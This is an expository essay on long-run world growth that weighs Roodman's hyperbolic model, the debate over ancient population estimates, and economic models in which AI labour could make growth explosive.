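The IMF published these figures in April 2026, and its forecast for the year was still 3.1% in October, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). World output in 2026 is therefore about the level the curve projected for 2022. The pandemic accounts for little of the gap. If output had grown by 3% in both 2020 and 2021, it would now be 1.25 times its 2019 level instead of 1.23. More of the gap comes from growth since 2022, which has stayed between 3% and 4% while growth on the curve has climbed to about 9%.

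This comparison uses the smooth curve, not Roodman's random paths, which spread out widely. A rough calculation from his published parameters gives a random path about a one in six chance of growing this little or less by 2026, so seven slow years are only mildly surprising under the model. But the model allows for them because it assumes yearly shocks of 10 percentage points, which the modern world economy does not have. The shortfall is also harder to attribute to chance because it continues a run of low results that was already decades long in 2019.

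### Steady growth as an assumption

Roodman bases his case for taking the hyperbola seriously on economic theory as well as on its fit to the data. He argues that standard theory predicts accelerating growth once one drops an assumption that economists made for convenience.

His fuller model has five inputs. Output is

A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

where A is technology, K is capital, P is population, H is education and skills, and R is natural resources. An exponent of 0.3 means that 1% more of an input raises output by about 0.3%. The exponents on everything except technology add up to 1, so doubling all the other inputs doubles output. Doubling technology as well doubles it again.

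In Solow's model, population and technology grow at fixed rates. If capital grows faster than they do, each new machine adds less to output than the last, and economic growth slows to the rate that population and technology allow. Roodman compares technology in this model to an anchor dragging along the seabed, which limits a ship's speed without stopping it.

Roodman then lets output affect every input, including technology and population. His whiteboard example starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. Over a generation, the economy invests enough to add one unit to each input, including technology. Doubling both technology and the ordinary inputs quadruples output. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764, a 49-fold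 increase. Without the growth in technology, output would have doubled every generation and growth would not have accelerated.

In this version, steady growth is possible only if the parameters balance exactly. Otherwise each input either dwindles or goes to infinity. To see how easily the outcome can change, Roodman simulated two Stone Age economies, each with many people but little technology, capital or skill. One started with about 0.3% less of these three inputs than the other and sank into permanent poverty. The other stagnated for a long time, then exploded around 1800. Roodman chose the starting values to produce that date, so the simulation shows that the same equations can produce long stagnation and sudden growth, but it does not explain why the take-off came when it did.

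Explosion can happen even when ideas get harder to find. Using β for how quickly they do, as in Kremer's model, Roodman's condition for explosive growth works out at

1/β > the combined exponent of the inputs that do not grow with output

If natural resources are the only such input, their exponent is 0.1, and growth explodes as long as β is below 10. This is Kremer's condition with λ set to 1 and a land share of a tenth. Roodman measured research by spending adjusted for consumer prices, whereas Bloom and colleagues adjusted it for the wages of skilled workers. Using consumer prices raised the modern American estimate of β from 3.1 to 4.0, which is still far below 10.

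Roodman also inferred β from the historical record. A B of 0.55 implies a β of about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.18, so a given investment in ideas added a roughly constant amount to technology over the past 12,000 years. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades, but that there was no clear trend over the longer period. The difference between a β of 0.8 and one of 4.0 is large enough to change the forecast once population stops responding to output.

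### From explosion to collapse

The earlier simulations held natural resources fixed. In another, Roodman let them regrow by 0.1% a year, while each unit of output used up a hundredth of a unit of resources. The economy began with one unit of resources and was otherwise the same as the one that exploded around 1800.

At first the change helped, because output was so small that resources grew faster than people used them. The take-off came about a thousand years earlier. But once output started to explode, it drove resources rapidly towards zero, and output fell with them. Resources had an exponent of only 0.1, but the formula multiplies the inputs together, so output falls to zero if any input does.

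Roodman chose the rates of regrowth and damage for illustration, and nobody in the simulation reacts when resources run short. Real societies can switch fuels, raise prices or pass laws, and he hopes this makes the scenario unrealistic. He uses it to answer people who dismiss accelerating growth because infinite output is impossible. The simulated economy accelerates for the same reasons as the others, but its output never becomes infinite. The impossibility of infinite output therefore rules out the simplest equations but not the feedback they describe.

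Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is "intrinsically unstable". If growth responds to size, a disturbance amplifies itself, and the economy may shoot up, crash or do both in turn. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion, and lists environmental damage, pandemics, nuclear war and AI itself among the possible causes of a collapse. The slow growth of recent decades might be permanent, or it might be a pause of about a century, like earlier ones that ended in a burst of innovation.

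The conclusion about instability depends on the same assumption as the rest of the model, that output feeds back into every important input. Under that assumption growth is steady only by chance, but without it Roodman's equations allow growth to be steady and to return to its old rate after a shock.

### How far Davidson trusts the forecast

Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, examined the model closely while preparing his own report on explosive growth. At first he thought it should count for more than ordinary forecasts over the long run, because it used more data and did not assume its conclusion. He changed his mind after comparing it with semi-endogenous models, in which steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. These models can explain both the acceleration before 1900 and the steadier growth since, while Roodman's can explain only the acceleration.

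The difference lies in population, which rises with output in Roodman's equations. Davidson thinks this stopped being true around 1880. If population no longer depends on output, its exponent of 0.3 is added to the 0.1 for natural resources, and growth explodes only if β is below 2.5. The modern estimate of β is too high at 4.0, but the long-run estimate is 0.8, so accelerating growth with a fixed population remains mathematically possible. Davidson discounts that possibility because parameters that allow it are hard to reconcile with a century of steady growth in the richest countries.

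He also objects to the forecast's starting point. The model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, while the leading economies were growing at about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and another 1.8 doublings lead to 24%, which is within the range that defines transformative AI. The model therefore starts halfway between actual growth and transformative growth, and the half it skips is the slower one, since the early doublings take the longest.

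Davidson corrected for this by forcing the model to start from a lower growth rate. In the original version, the median date for reaching 30% annual growth is 2043. Starting from 2% growth moves that date to 2110 at the earliest, or to between 2120 and 2140 if the correction fades over time. Starting from 3.5%, about the world average over the previous 20 years, moves it to around 2075. The 3.5% version is the fairest comparison because the model describes world output, and 2% is the rate for rich countries alone. The 2% rate becomes more relevant if poorer countries finish catching up. Davidson calls these adjustments crude and warns that they could overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. Even so, he would give them more weight than the original forecast when using past growth to predict the next few decades.

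Davidson is most sceptical about using the model to date the arrival of advanced AI. Some people had reasoned that if growth will reach 30% by the 2040s and only AI could cause it, then AI must arrive by the 2040s. Davidson would trust the model's predictions much more if AI restored the feedback from output to inventors. But the model cannot be used to predict when that will happen, because it is fitted to past output and describes growth only while the feedback is working.

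## The dispute over ancient data and a smooth curve, 2020 onward

Kremer's and Roodman's models both depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that those estimates are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before about 1500. In his essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he found very little support for the claim that the growth rate of the world economy rose in proportion to the economy's size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thought a single transition from slow to fast growth explained this at least as well as a trend going back millennia. Roodman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in long comments.

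### Where the ancient figures come from

Kremer's series has seven population figures for 10,000 to 500 BCE, rising from 4 million to 100 million. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Kremer took them from the 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones. Roodman, in his essay for Open Philanthropy, quotes McEvedy and Jones on their methods: "We haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." According to Kremer, only the estimates after 200 BCE rest mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses.

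Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, compared six series of world population and concluded that all of them are educated guesswork. Most compilers adjusted earlier compilers' figures, so the series are not independent, and agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right. HYDE, a widely used database of historical population and land use, is nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones until the twentieth century, and McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on estimates from the 1940s. Colin Clark's series, which Kremer used as a check, is worse. The demographer John Durand graded most of its figures D, meaning that Clark had assumed a growth rate without any data on the place and time. Another compiler, J. N. Biraben, drew a curve through published figures and extended it into the past.

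Even at face value, the figures do not rise smoothly. The growth rates below follow from the populations in Kremer's table.

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000–200 BCE | 50 to 150 | 0.14% |
| 200 BCE–1000 CE | 150 to 265 | 0.05% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
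| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% |
| 1750–1900 | 720 to 1,625 | 0.54% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 to 2,516 | 0.87% |

Growth between 1000 and 200 BCE was faster than in any other period before 1500, and over the next 1,200 years it was only about a third as fast. If the underlying trend was hyperbolic, either bad luck held growth below it for centuries or some of these figures are wrong.

Garfinkel fitted the usual equation to population data starting in 10,000 BCE and added later figures one at a time. B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. When he gave long intervals more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the period. But when he left out the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when growth was very slow, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's weighted regressions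 had found a significant relationship much earlier, but they also included Deevey's figures for the previous million years, which are even less certain.

The output series add little independent information about antiquity, because their compilers multiplied the same population estimates by incomes they mostly assumed. One of DeLong's series holds income per person constant, near subsistence, until 1500. The historian Bret Devereaux objects to this kind of assumption in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). He accepts Malthus's logic but doubts that its premises held at any given point in history, and he thinks ordinary people were better off under the Roman Empire than under some other societies. If Roman incomes were well above subsistence, output in 1 CE was higher, and growth over the following centuries slower, than such a series implies.

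### How much depends on the figure for 1 CE

The main sign of acceleration between the invention of farming and 1500 is that population seems to have grown faster after 1 CE than over the ten thousand years before. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. The average growth rate over an interval is the natural logarithm of the population ratio, divided by the number of years:

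ln(170/4)/10,000 = 0.037% a year before 1 CE

ln(425/170)/1,499 = 0.061% a year after

The table repeats this calculation with other values for 1 CE. The last column gives the scale exponent of the curve that passes exactly through all three figures.

| Population in 1 CE | Growth, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth, 1–1500 CE | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (a third lower) | 0.033% | 0.088% | 0.39 |
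| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.20 |
| 231 million (36% higher) | 0.041% | 0.041% | 0 |
| 255 million (half as high again) | 0.042% | 0.034% | −0.09 |

If the true population in 1 CE was 36% higher than Kremer's figure, growth did not accelerate, and if it was 50% higher, growth slowed down. An error of that size would not be surprising. Newberry quotes HYDE's compilers, who put the uncertainty at 75% for 1 CE and 95% for 10,000 BCE, based partly on their own judgement. The true population could just as easily have been lower than Kremer's figure, which would mean a stronger acceleration. But even Kremer's figures give a B of only 0.20 for this period, far below his estimate of about 1 for the whole record.

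The error would have to be larger to remove the acceleration from Roodman's output series, with true output in 1 CE almost 80% above his figure. This is mostly because his series has income per person rising from $467 in 1 CE to $626 in 1500, but those incomes are also estimates.

### What radiocarbon dates and Chinese history add

Archaeologists can estimate population growth without relying on the old compilations, because larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bone and other datable material. They add up the probability distributions of thousands of radiocarbon dates from a region, correct for the greater likelihood that older material has decayed, and treat the total as a measure of relative population.

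Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2015), applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, population there grew by an average of 0.041% ± 0.003% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Studies of Australia, Europe and North America as a whole had found similar rates. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado grew in number as fast in the long run as Europeans, who were farming or taking up farming over the period studied.

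This is a problem for both main models. Seven thousand years at 0.041% multiplies a population by about 18. If growth depended on the size of the local population with a B of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen almost fivefold, but the trend was close to exponential. In Hanson's model, farmers should have been growing far faster than foragers. These foragers were also growing about ten times as fast as Kremer's figures imply for the world between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE. If both rates are right, growth sped up as the ice age ended, before farming had spread. Zahid and colleagues suggest that the global climate or human biology regulated long-term growth. With death rates like those of modern foragers, a rise from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman would have doubled the growth rate, so something must have kept births and deaths very closely matched.

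Some of the growth in Wyoming and Colorado may reflect the filling of an empty continent, since the area was open to migration and people had reached the Americas not long before the period began. Zahid and colleagues checked their result against a growth rate from HYDE's compilers. That rate is independent of radiocarbon, but it comes from the guesswork that the radiocarbon method was supposed to replace.

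Garfinkel looked at radiocarbon studies of several regions, including China, and found that most of the graphs instead showed a huge, concentrated burst of growth. Archaeologists often linked the burst to the beginning of intensive farming, and in many of the graphs population then stayed flat or declined. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zahid and colleagues averaged over thousands of years. They also found real swings lasting a few centuries, in which population grew or declined at more than ten times the long-run rate, and they thought the arrival of farming could show up as one of these. Neither pattern looks like slow, steady acceleration. But Garfinkel worked from published graphs and did no statistical analysis, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data can't distinguish between the theories.

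Christiano trusted these data less because people leave different kinds of remains when they settle down, so the number of dates can jump without any change in population. He also noted that the bursts came at different times in different places, and said that simulated economies with continuous but noisy growth produce similar-looking graphs.

Christiano thought China's population series was the only one of Garfinkel's datasets that could count as evidence by itself. He thought it fit continuous acceleration when averaged over long periods, allowing for noise, whereas Garfinkel saw surges and contractions. On McEvedy and Jones's figures, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty, and more than doubled again in the eighteenth century. Although the second surge looks like the start of an industrial take-off, historians attribute much of it to maize and potatoes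 from the Americas, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. By one set of estimates, Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, while industry's share of the economy halved. Christiano accepted that the eighteenth-century surge was probably a blip. He still thought China might well have industrialised within another 500 or 1,000 years, a short delay on the scale of the whole record.

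### Whether Kremer's theory still predicts a hyperbola

Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may not produce hyperbolic growth if β is estimated from recent data. Hyperbolic growth requires the returns ratio λ/β to exceed land's share of output, so with λ at 1 and a land share of one third, β must be below 3. Kremer called this a weak condition, but Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1, which is just above the limit.

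The ancient figures are too uncertain to show which side of the limit β falls on. On the same assumptions, the B of 0.20 from Kremer's three population figures corresponds to a β of 2.4, but raising the 1 CE figure by half gives about 3.3. The objection also disappears if land's share is only 0.1, which Kremer used as an example for a model that includes capital.

Garfinkel's broader complaint was that the model attributes too much growth to inventions. From his reading on the history of farming, he thought growth before 1500 came largely from clearing land, spreading crops and animals to new places, and accumulating draught animals. He illustrated the problem with a thought experiment he admitted was unfair. Suppose as many people as were alive in 2020 had lived as foragers in 10,000 BCE, on a larger planet. If ideas get even slightly harder to find over time, Kremer's equation implies that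 these foragers would soon have had faster technological progress than we do, because there were as many of them and they had yet to make the easy discoveries.

Roodman replied that economists use "technology" for anything that raises output from the same inputs, including institutions and culture. More people also means more societies trying different arrangements and copying what works. That makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any cause of growth counts as technology.

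### Counting parameters and doublings

Christiano agreed that the estimates for 1 CE are too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated. But he thought discarding them did little to settle the dispute, because the slow growth recorded for those centuries had also been one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration. Without good data, the choice between the theories depends more on how plausible each was to begin with.

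Christiano favoured continuous acceleration because it is simpler. A model with three exponential eras needs several growth rates and transition dates to be about right, so, before considering the data, any particular version is less probable than a particular version of a model with fewer parameters. He added that people take the three eras seriously mainly because of the traditional story in which farming and industry arrived as revolutions, and that someone who rejects the ancient population figures as guesswork should not rely on that story either.

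Christiano's best evidence was the period since 1500, for which records are better. In Kremer's figures, growth rose from 0.21% a year to 0.54% and then 0.87%, without a sudden switch. Christiano said that three exponentials fit this period terribly, which is true if the switches between them are abrupt but not if the transition to industry is slow, as in Hanson's version.

Garfinkel answered that there is no reason to expect a transition lasting a few centuries to look like a sum of exponentials, especially in world totals, since new methods reached different countries at different times. The crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1492 also gave population a one-off boost that is weak evidence about the underlying pattern of growth. The data are also less reliable than they seem. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

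Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about how much weight to give the years before 1500. Those years make up about 96% of the time since 10,000 BCE, but Christiano preferred to count doublings of output, because he expected acceleration to come after a certain amount of growth rather than a certain number of years. In Roodman's series, output doubled 7.4 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and 7.1 times between 1500 and 2000. By that measure, the five centuries after 1500 contain nearly as much evidence as the 115 centuries before.

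This way of counting also gives extra weight to the slow growth since 1973. Christiano acknowledged this when he said that decades of stagnation should raise the probability of more. His conclusion from the record was modest: "maybe, maybe not". He thought even this was an important change for anyone who assumes that the future will be like the recent past.

### Which hypothesis to test

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested for a B of 1 instead of any B above zero, which Garfinkel called "a completely valid criticism." In Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That rules out a growth rate proportional to size (B = 1) but is compatible with both exponential growth (B = 0) and a fairly strong hyperbola. Garfinkel said that, with accurate data, he would consider the hyperbolic growth hypothesis consistent with the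 record from 5000 BCE to 1700 if B were not significantly below 0.5. His own result is borderline by that standard, because the interval ends at about 0.5.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had not specified how the data should scatter around a curve. Garfinkel had written that Kremer's main regressions only show that growth increased at some point. His example was a population with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards, for which the same regression would also find a B above zero. Roodman thought this missed part of the evidence. If Kremer's equation were wrong in that way, the errors would come in long runs, and Kremer had checked for this.

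Kremer's checks are not very reassuring, though. He reports the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated and lower when they come in runs. It is 1.10 in his main regression, low enough with 37 observations to indicate runs. It rises to 2.42 with evenly spaced dates, but that regression has only 11 observations. Roodman's point about method is correct, but applying it to Kremer's regression gives some support to Garfinkel's doubts.

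By the end of the exchange, Roodman's position was closer to Garfinkel's than the two forecasts suggest. He found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he put "significant weight" on all of them being in the past. His favourite part of the essay was the radiocarbon evidence. But he wanted a compact theory of episodic growth, meaning equations in which the present state of the economy determines when the next burst begins.

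### The case for a phase transition

In an addendum, Garfinkel explained why he leaned towards a "phase transition". On this view, the economy crossed some threshold around the Industrial Revolution, such as the removal of a barrier or the start of a new feedback loop, and moved from slow to fast growth within a few centuries. He knew of no prominent economic historian who believed that one stable process ran from early farming to the twentieth century, although some growth theorists do.

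He also draws on differences between countries. Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions, while China, with something like 30 times as many people and a comparable level of development, made little technological progress in the same period. This would be surprising if population size were the main cause. South Korea's growth rate has been roughly ten times North Korea's for much of its history, so bad institutions can hold growth far below what a country could otherwise achieve. Before 1800, every country may have faced similar barriers.

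Energy may have been one of the limits on output before coal. Nearly all power came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their energy or move it far. This loosely limited how much one person could produce. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, several changes reinforced one another. Expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Garfinkel also answered Roodman's request for a theory by pointing to formal models with transitions, including models in which a fast-growing industrial sector overtakes farming.

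Christiano thought that a long list of causes undermined the argument. Unless there is a reason for seven barriers to fall together, they will fall at different times, and growth will speed up gradually. Garfinkel replied that they did fall within the same few centuries, and that historians often describe some of them as causing others, though he found these accounts less than satisfying. Christiano also pointed out that growth had accelerated greatly between 1500 and 1800, before coal mattered much. If the conditions for a tipping point already included a large acceleration, a forecaster most needs to explain that earlier acceleration.

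Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, added that whether growth looks like steps or a curve depends partly on the scale at which one looks. Each invention gives a boost that fades as the invention spreads, because the farms that gain most from a tractor, for example, buy one first. When boosts come close together, total output looks like a smooth exponential, and when they are far apart, it looks stagnant. A brilliant manufacturing improvement in 1300 would barely have affected the total, since most of the economy was farming. Well-documented breakthroughs are therefore compatible with either steps or a smooth curve.

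Garfinkel considered the phase transition at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola. He thought that two past jumps in growth would by themselves suggest a better than even chance of another. On either view, he wrote, we should prepare for a possible acceleration in growth.

### Nielsen's claim that there was no take-off

Ron Nielsen, of Griffith University in Australia, uses largely the same kind of data to argue the opposite. In *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, Nielsen (2017) says that population and output followed hyperbolas, and that economists who describe stagnation followed by a take-off were misled by the shape of the curve. He is right that any hyperbola on ordinary axes looks flat and then nearly vertical, even though the same equation applies throughout. Like Yakovenko, he plots 1/N instead, so that a real change of trend would appear as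 a bend in a straight line.

For world population in billions, his line is

1/N = 8.724 − 0.004267 × year

The line in his plot reaches zero around 2045, but it begins in 1000 because the figure for 1 CE does not fit it. Nielsen explains that between about 500 BCE and 500 CE population moved from a fast hyperbola to a much slower one. The same slowdown appears in Kremer's table after 200 BCE. A hyperbola that needs new parameters halfway through is not one continuous law of growth, and a forecaster in 500 BCE who extended the earlier curve would have been badly wrong.

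His African data are even harder to reconcile with the absence of take-offs. Fitting them takes two lines, which meet around 1870, and the second is 4.2 times as steep as the first. The slope determines how fast a population of a given size grows, so growth at the same size roughly quadrupled. Nielsen calls this a change from one hyperbola to another, not an escape from stagnation, but most economists would call it a take-off.

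The data also limit Nielsen's argument. He used figures from Maddison, who, according to Newberry, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. The straight line between 1000 and 1500 is therefore only as reliable as the estimates Garfinkel rejected. From much the same evidence, Newberry saw two transitions in population, at the beginnings of farming and industry, but only one in income per person, at the Industrial Revolution.

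### What changes if the smooth curve is wrong

Karnofsky's best guess in *A note on historical economic growth* was that the record fits accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. He also distinguished between the ways he had used the record. If the acceleration turned out to be an illusion, the singularity date from Roodman's model would lose its basis. The theoretical argument that AI could cause explosive growth would lose only a historical example of the feedback it describes, because it comes from standard growth models rather than ancient population figures.

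Karnofsky had also used the long record to answer people who say that transformative AI would break a pattern of constant growth and so requires exceptional evidence. His answer requires only that the growth rate has changed greatly before, which is true whether it rose through distinct eras or along a hyperbola. He thought eras would make his case somewhat weaker. A single transition, which Garfinkel favoured, would weaken it further, since one jump is a poor basis for expecting another. Karnofsky also allowed that growth might have accelerated continuously in some periods and moved through distinct eras in others.

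### Which periods carry evidence

There is almost no evidence from before 10,000 BCE. Newberry points out that McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for that period partly on the population density of modern gorillas. The gap matters because Christiano conceded that continuous acceleration would be hard to defend if foragers had not been growing at all.

The average population growth rate between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE is fairly well established. A starting population of 4 million gives an average of 0.037% a year, and halving or doubling that population changes the average only to 0.044% or 0.031%. Radiocarbon dates give about the same rate. But a single average cannot show acceleration, and the population estimates within the period are too unreliable to give separate rates for shorter spans. From 1 to 1500 CE, population grew only about 2.5-fold, and error in the estimate for 1 CE could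 account for much of that growth.

The acceleration after 1500 is too large to be an error. Population grew by 0.34% a year between 1500 and 1900, compared with 0.04% over the previous 11,500 years. The two rates would be equal only if the population in 1500 had been 1.3 billion, three times the usual estimate. This is strong evidence that growth can speed up by a factor of eight or more, but it comes from one episode, which both a hyperbola and a phase transition can explain. The best data cover the years since 1950. Over that period, population growth rose to its peak and then fell by more than half, and output growth has slowed since the postwar boom.

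## How AI labour could restart the feedback: growth models from 2017 to 2023

Economists can argue that AI would accelerate growth without using ancient population figures. In standard growth models, human labour is the one important input that investment cannot increase. If AI supplies accumulable labour, meaning workers whose number grows as output is invested in them, the same models produce hyperbolic growth. In a 2001 model by Hanson, which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu describe in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, growth jumps from 4.3% a year to about 40% once machines do most jobs.

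### A machine that copies people

Karnofsky states the argument most plainly in *The Duplicator*. He imagines a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies any adult, including their skills and memories, for a price. With it, people could again turn extra output into more people with ideas, as they did before birth rates fell, but without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Karnofsky uses the machine as a stand-in for advanced AI or simulated people.

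His smallest example starts with two people, two units of food and one idea per person. Each idea doubles output, so food rises to eight units, which feeds eight people. Those eight people also have one idea each, and each idea raises output by only 50%, so food rises to 8 × 1.5^8, or about 205 units. Growth speeds up because the number of ideas grows faster than their quality declines.

In a longer example, 100 people produce 100 units a year, making one copy takes ten units, and the year's five ideas raise productivity by 5%. If the number of ideas stays proportional to the number of people, the same numbers in continuous time make the economy infinite after about 14 years. Karnofsky also tried a population that grew only exponentially, and his spreadsheet simulated about a thousand years without overflowing. The 14-year result depends on every idea always raising productivity by the same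 proportion, which corresponds to a β of 0 in Kremer's equation. Modern estimates of β are far higher, so the argument needs a version in which ideas get harder to find.

### From output to AI workers and back

Let K be everything that output can buy for use in production: machines, buildings, and the chips and robots that do the work. If AI can do every job, output is

y = A·K

where A is technology. Doubling K doubles output because, as Besiroglu explains in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, one can set up an identical copy of every existing production process. Economists call this the replication argument.

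Suppose a fixed share of output, i, pays for more capital. Ignoring wear and tear,

growth rate of K = i·y/K = i·A

Another fixed share pays for research. Kremer's equation for ideas still applies, with output in place of population, because output now buys the researchers:

growth rate of A = c·y^λ·A^(−β)

As before, λ measures the returns to research effort and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better technology makes capital grow faster, and more capital pays for more research. To find the scale exponent, suppose the two growth rates rise in step. Then y^λ·A^(−β) rises in proportion to A, so y^λ rises in proportion to A^(1+β). Output growth is also proportional to A, which gives

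growth rate of y = (a constant)·y^(λ/(1+β))

This is hyperbolic growth with a B of λ/(1+β). B is above 0 however large β is, so ideas becoming harder to find weakens the acceleration but cannot stop it. The economy can now keep growing just by building more workers. It needs new ideas only to grow faster, and any improvement in technology permanently raises the rate at which capital can multiply.

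The US estimates, with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, give a B of 0.24. Doubling capital provides a check. On the path where the growth rates rise in step, technology improves by 25%, so output rises 2.5-fold. Research effort also rises 2.5-fold, but ideas become twice as hard to find (1.25^3.1 ≈ 2), so technology grows 1.25 times as fast as before. Capital does too, because its growth rate is proportional to the level of technology. Each doubling of capital therefore takes a fifth less time than the last, and all the doublings together take five times as long as the first. If the first takes four years, output becomes infinite after 20 years.

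Some inputs may stay fixed whatever people invest, such as land or the sunlight reaching the earth. If their share is ρ, output is

y = A·K^(1−ρ)

and capital alone now has diminishing returns. Suppose technology rises as y^m. Capital must then rise as y^((1−m)/(1−ρ)), so its growth rate, i·y/K, rises as y^((m−ρ)/(1−ρ)). The growth rate of technology rises as y^(λ−βm). Setting the two exponents equal and solving for m gives

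B = (λ − ρβ)/(1 + (1−ρ)β)

With ρ at 0, this reduces to λ/(1+β). With a fixed input, growth is hyperbolic only if

λ/β > ρ

This is Kremer's condition with ρ in place of land's share, and the numerator of B is also Kremer's. The denominator appears because an economy takes time to build capital, while population in Kremer's model adjusts at once. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in a different notation. With λ/β at 0.32, they find that growth is explosive if accumulable inputs account for more than about 68% of the total.

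| Case | λ | β | ρ | B | Years to infinity once growth is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all work, nothing is fixed | 1 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Natural resources are fixed | 1 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 18 |
| A third of inputs are fixed | 1 | 3.1 | 1/3 | −0.01 | never |
| Human labour is fixed | 1 | 3.1 | 0.7 | −0.61 | never |
| Natural resources are fixed, long-run β | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 6 |

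The bottom row comes close to Roodman's B of 0.55 because he inferred a β of 0.8 from that figure. The rows with a β of 3.1 show that AI can make growth hyperbolic without making ideas easier to find, by reducing the fixed share of inputs from about 0.7 to 0.1 or less.

The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not its initial rate. If growth started at 3% a year with a B of 0.18, it would take about 165 years to reach 30%. Explosive growth this century therefore also requires either AI workers cheap enough to raise growth from the start or ideas that are easier to find than the US estimate implies.

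### Partial and full automation

The derivation assumes that AI does everything. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, also modelled the stages before full automation. In their model, output requires many tasks, and machines do the automated ones while people do the rest. The results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, tasks are complements, and the scarcest ones limit output.

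In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy as their products become cheap, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth then depends increasingly on the slow sectors. The same can happen as AI spreads. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year and eventually do almost all of them. Growth nevertheless settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of income because the few tasks left to them are essential.

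Research can follow the same pattern. A fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so their effective number keeps rising. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining research tasks each year raises effective research by 4% a year. If β is 3.1, technology then grows by 1.3% a year without more researchers, which is close to its recent rate in the United States. AI could therefore take over most research and only keep growth from slowing.

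| What AI does | Elasticity | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over some research tasks, once | Below 1 | Faster for a while, then back to the old rate |
| Takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Below 1 | Can be steady |
| Makes all goods, while technology improves at a fixed rate | Any | Rises without limit, but output is finite at every date |
| Does all research, while people make all goods | Any | Singularity if β is below 1 |
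| Does a large enough share of both | 1 | Singularity |

If technology in the third case improves by 1% a year, the part of growth that comes from investment doubles only about every 70 years. The fourth case is the general condition with λ at 1 and ρ at 1, because output cannot buy more of the workers who make goods. A β of 3.1 is far from meeting this condition. Automating research alone would therefore not produce a singularity, unless AI research has much better returns than research in general.

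The last case matters because it doesn't require full automation. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and AI doing the same share a of tasks in production and research, Aghion and colleagues' condition for a singularity becomes

a/(1−a) > β

so a β of 3.1 requires AI to do about 76% of tasks. With an elasticity below 1, even 99% is not enough. An elasticity above 1 would mean that ordinary capital could replace researchers and cause an explosion without any AI. That has not happened, which is one reason to assume a value below 1.

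Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War while economic growth has not accelerated. This is good evidence that one extremely cheap input does not transform an economy by itself, but weaker evidence about AI that can do whole jobs, since arithmetic never replaced most of what people do. Some limits would still apply to any worker. For example, power plants have improved only modestly since the war, and thermodynamics leaves little room for further improvement.

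### How much the remaining tasks hold back output

The size of a bottleneck is easy to calculate when the elasticity is 0.5. In that case

1/y = the average of 1/x over all tasks

where x is the amount of each task. Output behaves like the speed of a journey with many stages of equal length, because the time each stage takes adds to the total. If 90% of the stages become instant and the others stay as they were, the journey takes a tenth of the time. In the same way, if 90% of tasks become free and the rest stay fixed, output rises at most tenfold, however productive AI becomes.

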